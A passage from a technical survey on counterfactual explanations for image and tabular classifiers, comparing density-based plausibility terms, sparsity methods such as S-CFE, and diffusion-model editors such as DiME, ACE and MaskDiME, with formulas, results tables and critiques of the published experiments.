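Without an encoder, one can use a real example as the prototype, such as the $k$-th nearest member of the class. Van Looveren and Klaise did this with 569 breast cancer records, whose features are the mean, error and worst value of each of ten attributes of cell nuclei. The prototype lowered IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94, but the search changed more features. More of the changed features belonged to the same attribute, which makes sense because a larger worst radius usually goes with a larger mean radius. The edit that changes the fewest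 features may therefore not be the one that changes the fewest attributes.

### Three density estimates

A density estimate gives a number for how common inputs like $x'$ are within the target class. A kernel density estimate places a bump on each of $n$ real examples $x_i$ and averages the bumps:

$$\hat q(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x' - x_i\|_2^2}{2b^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $b$ sets the width of the bumps. If it is too small, the estimate is nearly flat between examples and gives the search no direction. If it is too large, the bumps merge and the estimate is high even in the gaps between real examples.

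A Gaussian mixture replaces the many bumps with a few wide ones, each with its own weight $\pi_j$, mean $\mu_j$ and covariance $\Sigma_j$:

$$\hat q(x') = \sum_{j} \pi_j\,\mathcal N(x' \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)$$

Each covariance matrix for 784 pixels has about 308,000 distinct entries. If some pixels are blank in every example, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the density can't be computed. A Gaussian is also densest at its mean, where hardly any examples lie. With 784 features, the log density is about 392 higher at the mean than at a typical example, so a search that keeps raising the density moves towards the average 4, which is a blurred image.

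The nearest-neighbour term is simpler. It finds the original input's $k$ nearest neighbours in the target class, averages them with more weight on those in crowded regions, and penalises the distance from $x'$ to this average. The average stays fixed during the search, so the term adds very little computation. It fails if the neighbours come from separate clusters, because their average then falls in the empty space between them. Sadiku and colleagues test all three estimates in *S-CFE* and use only three to five neighbours for this reason. Even with so few neighbours, averaging the pixels of two 4s with different slants produces an image that looks like one 4 laid over the other.

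### Why raw pixels are a poor basis for density

Suppose the nearest real example differs from the candidate by 0.2 in every feature, and the kernel's bandwidth is 0.5.

| Features | Squared distance | Height of the bump |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 784 | 31 | 6 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 150,528 | 6,021 | zero in ordinary computer arithmetic |

For inputs the size of photographs, the density and its gradient both vanish. Working with logarithms, or widening the bandwidth as the number of features grows, avoids the zeros, but a density over raw pixels can still barely detect an adversarial change. In the earlier linear example, changing every colour value of a photograph by 0.013 was enough to reach the target class. If this change is unrelated to the candidate's existing difference from the nearest example, it raises the squared distance between the two by only 0.4 per cent. Real photographs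 of one class differ from each other by far more than that.

Size is also a problem for a mixture, because one full covariance matrix for such a photograph has about 11 billion entries. Sadiku and colleagues report no kernel-density results even for digits, the largest inputs they test.

The usual remedy is to estimate density in fewer dimensions, as DeDUCE does with the classifier's embeddings. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) applies the Local Outlier Factor (LOF) to the compressed codes of a generative model, because density methods work better in fewer dimensions. LOF compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. *FCx* aims to give people feasible advice, for example on loan and job applications, so it provides little evidence about large images. Using compressed codes also makes the penalty depend on the encoder, which may suffer from feature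 collapse.

### One step for the class and one for the density

Shao and Kersting (2022), in *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models*, avoid weighing the two aims against each other by taking one gradient step for each. They use a sum-product network $S$, a density model built from weighted sums, which mix distributions, and products, which combine groups of features that the model treats as independent. It computes exact densities quickly. The first step moves from the original class $y$ towards the target class $y'$, and the second moves towards higher density:

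$$u = x + \epsilon_1\,\nabla_x\big[\log S(x \mid y') - \log S(x \mid y)\big], \qquad x' = u + \epsilon_2\,\nabla_u S(u)$$

In practice, the second formula should use the gradient of $\log S(u)$ instead of the gradient of $S(u)$. The log densities of the edited digits are around −725, so $S(u)$ is roughly $10^{-315}$ and its gradient is far too small to alter a picture. The gradient of $\log S(u)$ points in the same direction and is large enough to use.

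Their 2022 results on digits include FACE, a method that returns a real training example of the target class.

| Method | Average log density | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | −738.5 | 100 |
| Contrastive explanation method | −735.1 | 90 (any new class) |
| FACE | −733.7 | 54 |
| Two gradient steps | −725.1 | 71 |

The computed digits have a higher density than the real ones that FACE returns. They can hardly be more realistic than real digits, so the density score is probably higher for smooth, average-looking pictures, just as a Gaussian's density is highest at its mean. The network that produces this score also guided the second step, which favours the method in this comparison. On digits, 29 per cent of attempts missed the target, and nothing in the second step prevents it from undoing the first. On the other three data sets, at least 98 per cent of attempts succeeded.

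In a credit data set, one applicant had no other instalment plan. Wachter's method proposed both a bank plan and a store plan, although the form allows only one answer. The two-step method, which adds the density step, kept the three entries for that question adding up to one, but gave them fractional values of 0.18, 0.05 and 0.77. It also changed all nine entries shown for this applicant. Neither step limits the number of changed features, so a separate sparsity operation is still needed.

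Shao and Kersting also tested bird photographs, but their search space was 4,900 numbers from inside an image network, and they displayed the changes as heat maps, so the experiment doesn't show that two steps can produce a plausible photograph. In all four tests, the sum-product network was itself the classifier. Explaining a separate deep network would require training a sum-product network alongside it, and the two could assign different inputs to the target class.

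### A minimum density instead of a reward

Requiring a minimum density avoids the drift towards the average, because the requirement has no further effect once the input is common enough. *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) looks for the input closest to the original among those that the classifier assigns to the target class and that have at least a chosen density. Artelt and Hammer object that autoencoder and prototype penalties guarantee neither plausibility nor validity and need extensive tuning.

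To make the problem easy to solve, they replace the Gaussian mixture with its largest single component. This never overstates the density, and with $m$ components it understates it by at most a factor of $m$. Requiring component $j$ to reach the minimum is then the same as

$$(x'-\mu_j)^{\top}\,\Sigma_j^{-1}\,(x'-\mu_j) + c_j \le r$$

where $c_j$ collects the constants of that component and $r$ depends on the chosen minimum. The permitted region is a solid ellipsoid around the mean. Artelt and Hammer solve one problem for each ellipsoid and keep the closest result. If the classifier is linear, each problem is convex, so a solver can find its best solution or establish that none exists. The same approach works for decision trees. A deep network's class regions aren't convex, and the guarantee disappears.

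Artelt and Hammer also prove that if a classifier correctly classifies both the original input and the nearest sufficiently dense point of the target class, that point is the counterfactual. The awkward consequence is that one can then leave the classifier out of the calculation. In the earlier example with one feature, if the target class is dense enough throughout its range from 8 to 10, the answer is 8 whether the boundary is at 3, 5 or 7.

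They welcome this because it simplifies the computation. But it is a drawback for someone trying to understand a classifier, because every classifier that meets the condition gets the same explanation. A strong plausibility requirement can make a counterfactual describe the data rather than the classifier. Comparing the result with that of a run without the plausibility term shows how much of the edit was needed to change the classifier's output.

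### The classifier's own energy

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) addresses this problem with ECCCo, a method that uses what the classifier itself has learned about the data. ECCCo combines ideas from energy-based modelling and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate, so a small set indicates low uncertainty.

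Energy-based modelling commonly treats a classifier's raw score $s_{y'}(x')$ as the log density of the input within the class, up to a constant:

$$p(x' \mid y') \propto e^{\,s_{y'}(x')}, \qquad E(x', y') = -\,s_{y'}(x')$$

A low energy means the input is typical of the class according to the classifier. An energy penalty needs no autoencoder or separate density model, although conformal prediction needs some labelled examples for calibration.

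Energy depends on the overall level of the class scores, while the classification loss depends only on the differences between them. If all ten scores for a picture of static rise by 5, the class probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the energy falls by 5. Ordinary training therefore doesn't constrain the overall level, and a search can lower the energy by finding absurd inputs with high scores for every class. The energy penalty can indicate plausibility only if training has also shaped that level.

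*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* accepts this dependence on the model and claims that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the classifier has learned realistic explanations of the data. An implausible counterfactual would then be evidence against the classifier, whereas a method that uses an external density model can produce a plausible counterfactual even for a bad classifier. The support for this claim is experimental, and a single implausible counterfactual could also come from a search that ended in a poor local solution.

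### The proximal step

None of these terms leaves any feature exactly unchanged. Adding the L1 distance to an ordinary gradient search doesn't reliably do so either, because the L1 gradient has the same size on both sides of zero. The search pushes a pixel with a tiny positive change past zero, then back, so the pixel keeps hovering around its original value.

A proximal step treats the sparsity penalty separately. The search first takes a gradient step on all the smooth terms, which gives a list of proposed changes $v$. It then replaces $v$ with the list $u$ that best balances closeness to $v$ against the penalty $g$:

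$$\mathrm{prox}(v) = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\|u - v\|_2^2 + g(u)$$

This has a direct formula for the penalties below, and the table shows the results for the proposed changes (0.9, 0.4, −0.2, 0.05). The penalty in the second row is the sum of the square roots of the absolute changes.

| Sparsity rule | Result |
|---|---|
| L1, threshold 0.3 | (0.6, 0.1, 0, 0) |
| Square-root penalty, threshold 0.3 | (0.85, 0.32, 0, 0) |
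| L0, threshold 0.3 | (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0) |
| At most one changed feature | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) |

L1 shrinks the changes it keeps because it adds a penalty of 0.3 for every unit of change. Reducing the first change below 0.9 lowers the penalty at that rate, while the term for departing from the proposal rises at a rate that starts at zero and grows. The two rates balance at 0.6, which is 0.3 below the proposal. An L0 penalty adds a fixed amount for each changed feature, whatever the size of the change. Shrinking a nonzero change doesn't reduce this penalty, so the first change stays at 0.9. A penalty of 0.045 per feature gives the threshold of 0.3, because cancelling a change of $v_i$ adds $v_i^2/2$ to the departure term, which equals 0.045 when $v_i$ is 0.3.

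In an image, this shrinkage can make a new stroke too faint. Raising the weight on the classification loss restores the stroke, but also lets more features past the threshold. This is one reason L1 edits tend to change more pixels than necessary.

The threshold should equal the step size times the weight $\beta$, but the formula that Dhurandhar and colleagues print uses $\beta$ alone. With their $\beta$ of 0.1 and initial step size of 0.01, it acts like an L1 weight of 10, so a feature can leave zero only if its gradient exceeds 10. If no gradient is that large, the threshold resets every proposed change to zero and the next step starts from the same place. Van Looveren and Klaise describe the same symptom, in which the L1 term cancels all the changes because the weight on the classification loss is too small.

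### S-CFE line by line

Sadiku and colleagues use a differentiable plausibility term and allow at most $m$ features to change. Their algorithm can be described in terms of the change $\delta$ from the original input $x$.

1. Set $\delta$ and a look-ahead point $v$ to zero.
2. Compute the gradient at $v$ of the smooth terms, $h(v) = \|v\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\ell(x+v, y') - \tau\,\hat q(x+v)$.
3. Take a gradient step with step size $\eta$: $s = v - \eta\,\nabla h(v)$.
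4. Clip each entry of $s$ so that its feature stays within the permitted range. Keep the $m$ most useful changes and set the others to zero. This gives the new $\delta$.
5. Look ahead in the direction of the latest movement: $v = \delta_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\delta_{\text{new}} - \delta_{\text{old}})$.
6. Repeat from step 2 with a smaller $\eta$. After 200 rounds, return $x + \delta$.

Step 2 includes the distance, the classification loss and the density estimate, and any differentiable replacement would work. The classification loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, and it is zero once the target class scores highest. It then contributes no gradient, so the target class may end up only narrowly ahead. Requiring a positive margin would widen that lead.

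In step 4, the largest proposed changes aren't always the most useful ones to keep. Suppose $m$ is 1, pixel A has a proposed rise of 0.9 but can rise by only 0.1, and pixel B has a proposed rise of 0.6 and can rise by the full amount. Keeping A reduces the squared distance to the proposal by $0.9^2 - 0.8^2 = 0.17$, whereas keeping B reduces it by $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the algorithm keeps B. Ranking the proposals before clipping would have kept A, and clipping would then have cut its rise to 0.1.

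Step 5 accelerates the search. The factor $\alpha$ starts at 0, then takes the values 0.28 and 0.43, and approaches 1, so the steps get larger when progress continues in one direction. The look-ahead point can have up to $2m$ changed features and can leave the permitted range. The returned $\delta$ always comes from step 4, so it has at most $m$ changed features and stays within the range.

### What the convergence result guarantees

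Sadiku and colleagues, citing earlier work, state that the accelerated method converges to a critical point "under some mild conditions". A critical point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. If the limit is 25 pixels and the result changes 25, no small adjustment to those pixels lowers the objective to first order, but changing 25 different pixels could still give a much better result.

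The convergence result also does not guarantee that the classifier assigns the picture to the target class or that the picture is plausible, because the objective encourages both only through penalties. The result concerns the limit of infinitely many steps, while the experiments stop after 200.

The theorem's conditions may not even hold in these experiments. The method assumes that the gradient of the smooth terms never changes abruptly. But the classification loss has a kink where the target becomes the highest-scoring class, and the networks for the housing and wine data use rectified linear units, which have kinks at zero. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the algorithm's performance here, though the algorithm may still work well.

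### Results on housing, wine and digits

In 2024, Sadiku and colleagues compared S-CFE with the contrastive explanation method and a density-based baseline from 2023, which combines the nearest-neighbour term with an L1 penalty. They used 100 test inputs for housing, 100 for wine and 1,000 for digits. A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 indicates an inlier, and they took values above 1.5 to suggest an outlier.

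| Data and method | Validity (%) | Changed features | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing (12 features), S-CFE with kernel density | 100 | 2.0 | 1.23 |
| Housing, S-CFE with Gaussian mixture | 100 | 2.0 | 1.12 |
| Housing, S-CFE with neighbours | 100 | 2.0 | 1.17 |
| Housing, density-based baseline | 100 | 6.9 | 1.27 |
| Housing, contrastive explanation method | 94 | 3.0 | 1.36 |
| Wine (13 features), S-CFE with kernel density | 100 | 2.0 | 0.99 |
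| Wine, S-CFE with Gaussian mixture | 100 | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| Wine, S-CFE with neighbours | 100 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
| Wine, density-based baseline | 100 | 7.1 | 1.03 |
| Wine, contrastive explanation method | 92 | 5.1 | 1.07 |
| Digits (784 features), S-CFE with Gaussian mixture | 99.1 | 25 | 1.21 |
| Digits, S-CFE with neighbours | 99.8 | 25 | 1.30 |
| Digits, density-based baseline | 99.3 | 118 | 1.32 |

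The last two rows give the clearest comparison, because both methods use the neighbour term and differ mainly in the sparsity rule. Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit reduced the number of changed pixels from 118 to 25, with no loss of validity and almost the same LOF.

But Sadiku and colleagues chose the limit of 25 pixels, just as they chose the limit of two features on the housing and wine data. The result shows that changing 25 pixels is nearly always enough to change this classifier's answer, but not that S-CFE found the smallest possible number. The baseline also had no limit. DeDUCE and JSMA had already averaged 21 and 26 changed pixels in the 2021 comparison, though on different networks. A fairer test would run S-CFE at several limits and give the baseline the same limits, for instance by keeping only its largest changes.

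The plausibility results are weaker than they look. The baseline's LOF on digits has a standard deviation of 2.24, so its average over 1,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.07, and the mixture version's advantage of 0.11 is modest. As described, LOF is also computed using neighbours from the whole data set rather than only the target class. A 9 with 25 altered pixels may therefore score well because it is still close to other 9s, even if it doesn't look like a 4.

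Sparser edits weren't always more plausible either. With the neighbour term, the square-root penalty changed 81 pixels on average and had an LOF of 1.20, better than the 1.30 for edits of 25 pixels. With the mixture, the square-root penalty had the worse LOF, 1.34 compared with 1.21.

The published L2 distances must use a scale other than the 0 to 1 range that the description of the data implies for each pixel. If 25 pixels change within that range, the L2 distance can't exceed 5, but the reported average is 6.74.

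In a separate test with linear classifiers, Sadiku and colleagues compared S-CFE with Artelt and Hammer's convex method. They reduced the housing and wine data to eight principal components, which are weighted combinations of the original features. S-CFE was again set to change one component, while the convex method changed an average of 1.13 for housing and 1.37 for wine. The convex method's counterfactuals stayed closer to the original. Changing a single component can alter every feature in the original record.

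The experiments support limiting the number of changed features to get sparse edits. But all three data sets are small, so the results don't show that the density terms would keep a photograph realistic.

### Setting the weights

A weight that works for one term is a poor guide to the right weight for another, because the terms have different units. Van Looveren and Klaise used 100 for the reconstruction error, which is computed over all the pixels, and 200 for the prototype term on its own, which is computed over a compressed code. Comparing the L2 norms of the weighted gradients, recorded every ten steps or so during a trial run, is more informative. If one norm is consistently more than about ten times the others, its term determines the direction of the search almost alone.

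In practice, one can start with only the classification loss and a generous limit on changed features, leaving out the plausibility term. Dhurandhar and colleagues start the loss weight at 0.1 and multiply it by ten whenever a search fails to change the class. After a success, one can try values between the last failure and that success. One then adds the plausibility term with a small weight and raises that weight until the pictures stop improving or the class change starts to fail. If the method requires a minimum density instead of using a plausibility term, one sets that minimum, for example at the density that 90 per cent of real examples in the target class exceed.

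The results themselves also show which term dominates.

| Dominant part | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Classification loss | The target probability rises quickly while the plausibility penalty gets steadily worse |
| L1 or L2 distance | The result is the original input, or nearly so |
| Plausibility term | Different originals lead to nearly the same picture, or the class doesn't change |
| Limit on changed features | Most of the chosen pixels sit at 0 or 1, and the target still isn't reached |

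The opposite problem is a term that has no effect. In that case, repeating the search from the same starting point with the term's weight set to zero produces almost the same picture.

Sadiku and colleagues tuned the plausibility and sparsity weights separately for every test input, trying values from 0.001 to 1,000 for each. This raises the success rate but makes explanations harder to compare, since one input may need a larger edit only because its search used different weights. For comparisons across inputs, it is better to use the same weights throughout, chosen on a separate set of examples, and report the failures.

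A strict limit on changed features removes the need for a sparsity weight. To choose the limit, one can run the search with limits of 100, 50, 25 and 12 pixels and compare the resulting images and success rates. If the 12-pixel edit reaches the target only by turning isolated pixels fully black or white, an edit that changes more pixels is probably the better explanation.

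## Searching through a generative model and restoring unchanged regions

A plausibility penalty competes with the other terms of the objective, and an adversarial change to a photograph hardly affects its density under a model of raw pixels. A stricter approach is to search over a generative model's inputs instead of over pixels, so that every candidate is an image the model can produce. But changing the input regenerates the whole image, so the search needs a separate way to restore sparsity.

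### Searching over a code

Joshi and colleagues took this approach in 2019 with REVISE. It uses an autoencoder whose decoder $G$ turns a short code $z$ into a picture. The search starts from the code of the original input and minimises

$$\min_{z}\ \ell\big(f(G(z)), y'\big) + \lambda\, d\big(x, G(z)\big)$$

Let $g$ be the input gradient of the classification loss at the current picture, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of each pixel with respect to each number in the code. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the code is $J^{\top}g$. A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ on the code changes the picture by about $-\eta\,JJ^{\top}g$, whereas the same step on the pixels would change it by $-\eta\,g$.

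Suppose a picture has three pixels and the third is a corner pixel that is blank in all the training data. The code has two numbers. The first changes the pixels at rates of (0.6, 0.5, 0) and the second at rates of (0.1, −0.2, 0). The classifier has a large leftover weight on the corner, so its gradient is (−1, 0, −5). With a step size of 1, the two searches make these changes:

| Search | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Corner pixel |
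|---|---|---|---|
| Over pixels | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Over the code | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0 |

The search over the code doesn't change the corner, because the decoder never puts ink there. But it changes pixel 2, which has no effect on the classifier's output, because the decoder can't change pixel 1 without changing pixel 2.

In a real decoder, nearly every number in the code influences nearly every pixel, which is why REVISE altered almost the whole picture in the digit comparison. Part of that change was there before the search moved the code, because an autoencoder doesn't reproduce its input exactly. Adding only the difference $G(z') - G(z)$ to the original picture would remove this part, but changing the code would still alter nearly every pixel.

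Goldwasser and Hooker's 2025 method also attacks a compressed representation of the image. Most other recent methods for photographs replace the autoencoder with a diffusion model, which produces sharper pictures.

### How a diffusion model edits a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each picture $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

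The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where only noise remains. A network learns to predict the noise in the noisy picture. To generate a new picture, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. To edit an existing picture, one adds noise only up to an intermediate step and then removes it the same way. This keeps the layout while the model redraws the details.

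A classifier can steer this process. At each step the network proposes a slightly cleaner picture with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma$, and the method shifts the proposal against the gradient of a loss $L$:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal N\big(\mu - \Sigma\,\nabla L,\ \Sigma\big)$$

The amount of noise at the start limits what can change. Zeng and colleagues measured this with edits meant to add or remove a smile in photographs of faces. On a scale from 0 for the original to 1 for pure noise, 87.3 per cent of the edits reached the target class at a level of 0.2, and 99.9 per cent did at 0.4. More noise did not improve validity further, but it raised the FID from 2.0 at 0.4 to 12.6 at 0.8. Their method uses one noise level throughout, so the best value may differ for methods that start at a high level and work down.

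### DiME, cone projection and ACE

An ordinary classifier is trained on clean images, so its gradient at a noisy image is unreliable. DiME (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), the first method to steer a diffusion model towards counterfactuals, addresses this by computing the loss on a clean image. At every step, it finishes the denoising from the current noise level, computes the loss on the result, and then returns to the noisy image to take a single step. With 60 steps, this takes roughly 1,800 runs of the denoising network. The loss combines the classification loss, the L1 distance to the original, and a perceptual distance, which compares the two images' features inside another network. If the search fails, DiME repeats it with a larger weight on the classification loss.

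DiME takes the gradient at the clean picture and divides it by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, instead of passing it back through the denoising network. Adversarial directions can therefore enter the step, and only the later denoising can remove them.

FastDiME, a faster version from 2024, replaces the inner denoising with a one-step estimate, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the predicted noise:

$$\hat x = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

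This estimate approximates the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurry when there is a lot of noise.

Augustin and colleagues added a robust classifier as a helper in their 2022 method, Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE). According to *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), when the helper's gradient disagrees with that of the classifier being explained, DVCE projects the helper's gradient onto a cone around the explained classifier's gradient. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two gradients and $\alpha$ the half-angle of the cone. If $\theta$ is at most $\alpha$, the helper's gradient stays the same. Otherwise, the nearest point on the cone replaces it. This point lies at angle $\alpha$ to the explained classifier's gradient, and its length is the original length times $\cos(\theta-\alpha)$, or zero once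 $\theta-\alpha$ reaches 90 degrees.

If the cone's angle is 30 degrees and the helper gradient is at right angles to the ordinary one, the projected gradient is half as long as the helper gradient and lies 30 degrees from the ordinary one. A short step along it raises the ordinary classifier's target score by $\cos 30° \approx 87$ per cent of the most that a step of that length could. The cone thus ensures progress on the classifier being explained, while the helper supplies cleaner structure. But only the helper may use some of the visible features, so the earlier objection to substitute classifiers still applies in part.

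ACE, which Jeanneret and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with an adversarial attack that changes the image. It noises and denoises each candidate image before passing it to the classifier, and it backpropagates the gradient through the whole process. Specks that denoising would erase can't affect the classifier's output, so adding them doesn't help the attack.

### Putting the original pixels back

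ACE's objective includes L1 and L2 penalties, which make the edit smaller. They can't make it exactly sparse, because the denoising still redraws every pixel slightly. To get exact zeros, ACE copies original pixels back after the search:

1. Compute the absolute difference between the original and the edited picture at each pixel.
2. Mark the pixels with the largest differences. This set is the mask.
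3. Keep the edit inside the mask and restore the original outside it.

ACE combines the two pictures with RePaint, a 2022 method for filling in missing parts of images, because pasting them together directly would leave a visible seam. RePaint adds noise to the edited picture again and removes it step by step. At every step, it replaces the area outside the mask with the original picture, noised to the same level, so the network processes the edited region together with its real surroundings and can blend the border.

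Repainting at the end can undo the class change, since some of the edits it removes may have helped to cause it. Bender and colleagues repaint after every gradient step in their smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), which keeps the edits sparse throughout the search. The classifier then evaluates images with the restored pixels already in place.

A mask made from differences also marks where the generator changed the picture most, whether or not the classifier responds there. If the generator restyles the hair while slightly raising the corners of the mouth, the mask keeps the new hair and may discard the smile. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compared the step-by-step changes under different masks and found that a pixel-difference mask gave nearly the same scattered changes as no mask. They build their masks from the classifier's gradient instead.

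### MaskDiME step by step

MaskDiME, published in February 2026, reuses DiME's loss with an existing diffusion model and needs no further training. It keeps a noisy image, $z_t$, and an estimate of the clean image, $x_t$, in parallel.

1. Add noise to the original $x$ up to step 60 of 200. Use $x$ itself as the first clean picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at $x_t$. Take absolute values and average them over the three colours, which gives one number per pixel.
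3. Mark the top 5 per cent of pixels for smiles, or the top 10 per cent for other tasks, as the mask $M^z$. Mark the top half of those, or the top quarter for larger face photographs, as the smaller mask $M^x$. Widen both slightly to close small gaps.
4. Take a guided denoising step inside $M^z$. Outside it, use the original with the amount of noise that belongs to the next step.
5. Estimate the clean picture $\hat x$ with the one-step formula and combine it with the original: $x_{t-1} = M^x\,\hat x + (1-M^x)\,x$.
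6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

Pixels outside the final mask stay unchanged, but the percentage in step 3 doesn't determine the size of the edit because the mask is then widened. Pictures in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, have 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384. The larger mask starts with about 820 of them and the smaller one with about 410. Widening can turn a lone pixel into a 5 by 5 block. If the 410 pixels formed a compact region such as a mouth, the mask would stay small, but if they were scattered, the widened mask could cover more than half of the picture. The method therefore works best when the gradient is already concentrated.

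Guo and colleagues noticed that with a single mask, the classifier's gradient shrinks as the clean picture approaches the target class, and the two terms that pull towards the original come to dominate. The second mask solves this by restoring more of the original in the clean picture, which keeps it further from the target and the classifier's gradient strong.

They tested the components on smiles in CelebA. They counted the changed attributes using a network that recognises 40 facial attributes, such as hair colour.

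| Version | Validity (%) | FID | Changed attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2 | 3.17 | 3.72 |
| One-step estimate, no mask | 55.2 | 95.76 | 6.15 |
| Gradient eight times stronger, no mask | 100 | 15.94 | 5.71 |
| Same, with a fixed mask | 99.7 | 4.21 | 2.98 |
| Same, with one adaptive mask | 100 | 0.71 | 2.66 |
| Same, with two adaptive masks | 100 | 0.71 | 2.78 |

Used alone, the one-step estimate makes the results much worse. A stronger gradient restores validity, and the adaptive mask then removes most of the damage to the image. The second mask leaves the FID unchanged and slightly increases the number of changed attributes, but it shifts the classifier's output further toward the new class, raising the score for this shift from 0.81 to 0.87.

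The FID exaggerates MaskDiME's improvement over DiME because restoring most of a real photograph automatically lowers the score, a bias that Guo and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer version compares counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with the other half. MaskDiME scores 3.29 and DiME 4.89 on this version, a smaller gap than on the original FID, where they score 0.71 and 3.17.

ImageNet is harder because the classifier has many classes and its gradients are noisier. The table gives results for three pairs of classes, in this order: sorrel horse and zebra, Persian and Egyptian cat, and cougar and cheetah. The RCSB method selects a region from the classifier's gradients in advance and keeps it fixed.

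| Method | Validity (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0, 0, 0 | 223, 323, 268 |
| FastDiME | 14, 20, 18 | 97, 194, 133 |
| ACE with L1 | 47, 85, 77 | 85, 94, 70 |
| DVCE | 58, 99, 99 | 33, 47, 47 |
| RCSB | 95, 100, 100 | 8, 23, 17 |
| MaskDiME | 100, 100, 100 | 33, 36, 37 |

MaskDiME nearly always reaches the target, but RCSB's images score much better on FID, so adapting the mask is not always an advantage. Guo and colleagues warn that noisy gradients can put the mask in the wrong place on ImageNet, and a method that recomputes its mask at every step depends on those gradients throughout. Guo and colleagues took the other methods' results from earlier papers, so the experimental setups may not match exactly.

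### Newer designs

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 keep the generator but change what the search optimises.

| Method | What changes during the search | How the classifier is involved | What limits the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | The picture | Gradient of a smoothed copy | L1 penalty, repainting at every step |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | A compressed code | Gradient of a smoothed copy | L1 and L2 on the code, difference mask |
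| FiRe | A noisy picture at one noise level | Its own gradient | Gradient masks, early stopping |
| CounterFlow | Nothing, a trained network moves the picture | Loss during training | Training on pairs of similar pictures |
| DiDAE | One component of an embedding | Chooses the direction, checks the result | One component at a time |

Bender and colleagues designed SCE around the observation that a realistic picture can still be adversarial. A classifier's score also has small, accidental bumps between one realistic picture and the next, and a search for the smallest edit will find them. They therefore use adversarial training and smoother activation functions to train a second network that reproduces the classifier's outputs. The search follows this network's gradient, but the original classifier's output determines when it stops. To show more than one reason for a decision, SCE runs again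 and blocks the changes it made the first time. For a classifier of blond hair, one run changed the hair colour and another changed features associated with gender.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) applies the same idea to large photographs without training a generator for each data set. It searches the compressed codes of Stable Diffusion 3, a general-purpose image generator, and edits faces of up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or about 3.1 million features. After each step, it resets the parts of the code where the decoded picture differs little from the original. To find a second counterfactual, Zeid and Bender intend to block the regions that the first one changed, but the mask printed in the paper marks the regions that the first one left unchanged. With the paper's reset formula, this mask would block everything except the regions already edited, so an implementation should invert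 it.

FiRe, the 2026 method of Zeng and colleagues, keeps the noise level at 0.4 and updates the same noisy picture up to 15 times. A network trained to predict the clean picture does so in one run. Changes build up in the noisy picture over successive updates, so a mask that moved between updates could erase a partly formed change, such as a smile. FiRe therefore lets the noisy picture change wherever any mask so far has allowed it, but applies only the current mask, with softened edges, to the visible picture. The updates weaken as the target probability approaches 85 per cent, where the search stops.

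On larger face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, FiRe's smile edits had an FID of 1.98 and changed 1.22 attributes, compared with 2.51 and 1.41 for MaskDiME. Without early stopping, FiRe's figures rose to 3.47 and 1.42, so its lead in this test came entirely from the stopping rule, and MaskDiME might gain as much from early stopping. On chest X-rays, where the aim was to remove a pacemaker that a classifier could use as a shortcut, both methods always reached the target class, and FiRe had the better FID, 17.4 against 22.0.

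CounterFlow removes the search altogether. Sevellec and colleagues train a network $v$ to move pictures directly from one class to another. For each picture $x_0$ that the classifier assigns to the original class, they find a similar picture $x_1$ that it assigns to the target class, and train the network on the straight line between them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v(x_t, t, y, y') \approx x_1 - x_0$$

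A second loss, with a weight of 0.1, measures whether a short step along $v$ moves the classifier's output towards the target. Once trained, the network needs only the original picture and the two classes. It changes the picture in 40 small steps without further gradients.

On CIFAR-10, all of CounterFlow's edits reached the target class. Their FID against real pictures of that class was 62.5, compared with 115.0 for an older method with a separate generator for each pair of classes. Sevellec and colleagues tested only digits and CIFAR-10, so CounterFlow's performance on large photographs is unknown. CounterFlow also has no mask or penalty to keep unrelated pixels unchanged. Sevellec and colleagues observed that the classifier's prediction usually changes early on the path and that the remaining steps mostly make the picture more plausible, so much of the visible edit is not needed to change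 the prediction.

### Editing one concept of a foundation model

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use generators to study large pretrained image encoders such as CLIP and the classifiers built on them. Their method, DiDAE, has a dictionary of directions in the encoder's embedding space, each of which should correspond to one concept. An edit moves the embedding $z$ along a single direction $v_k$:

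$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k$$

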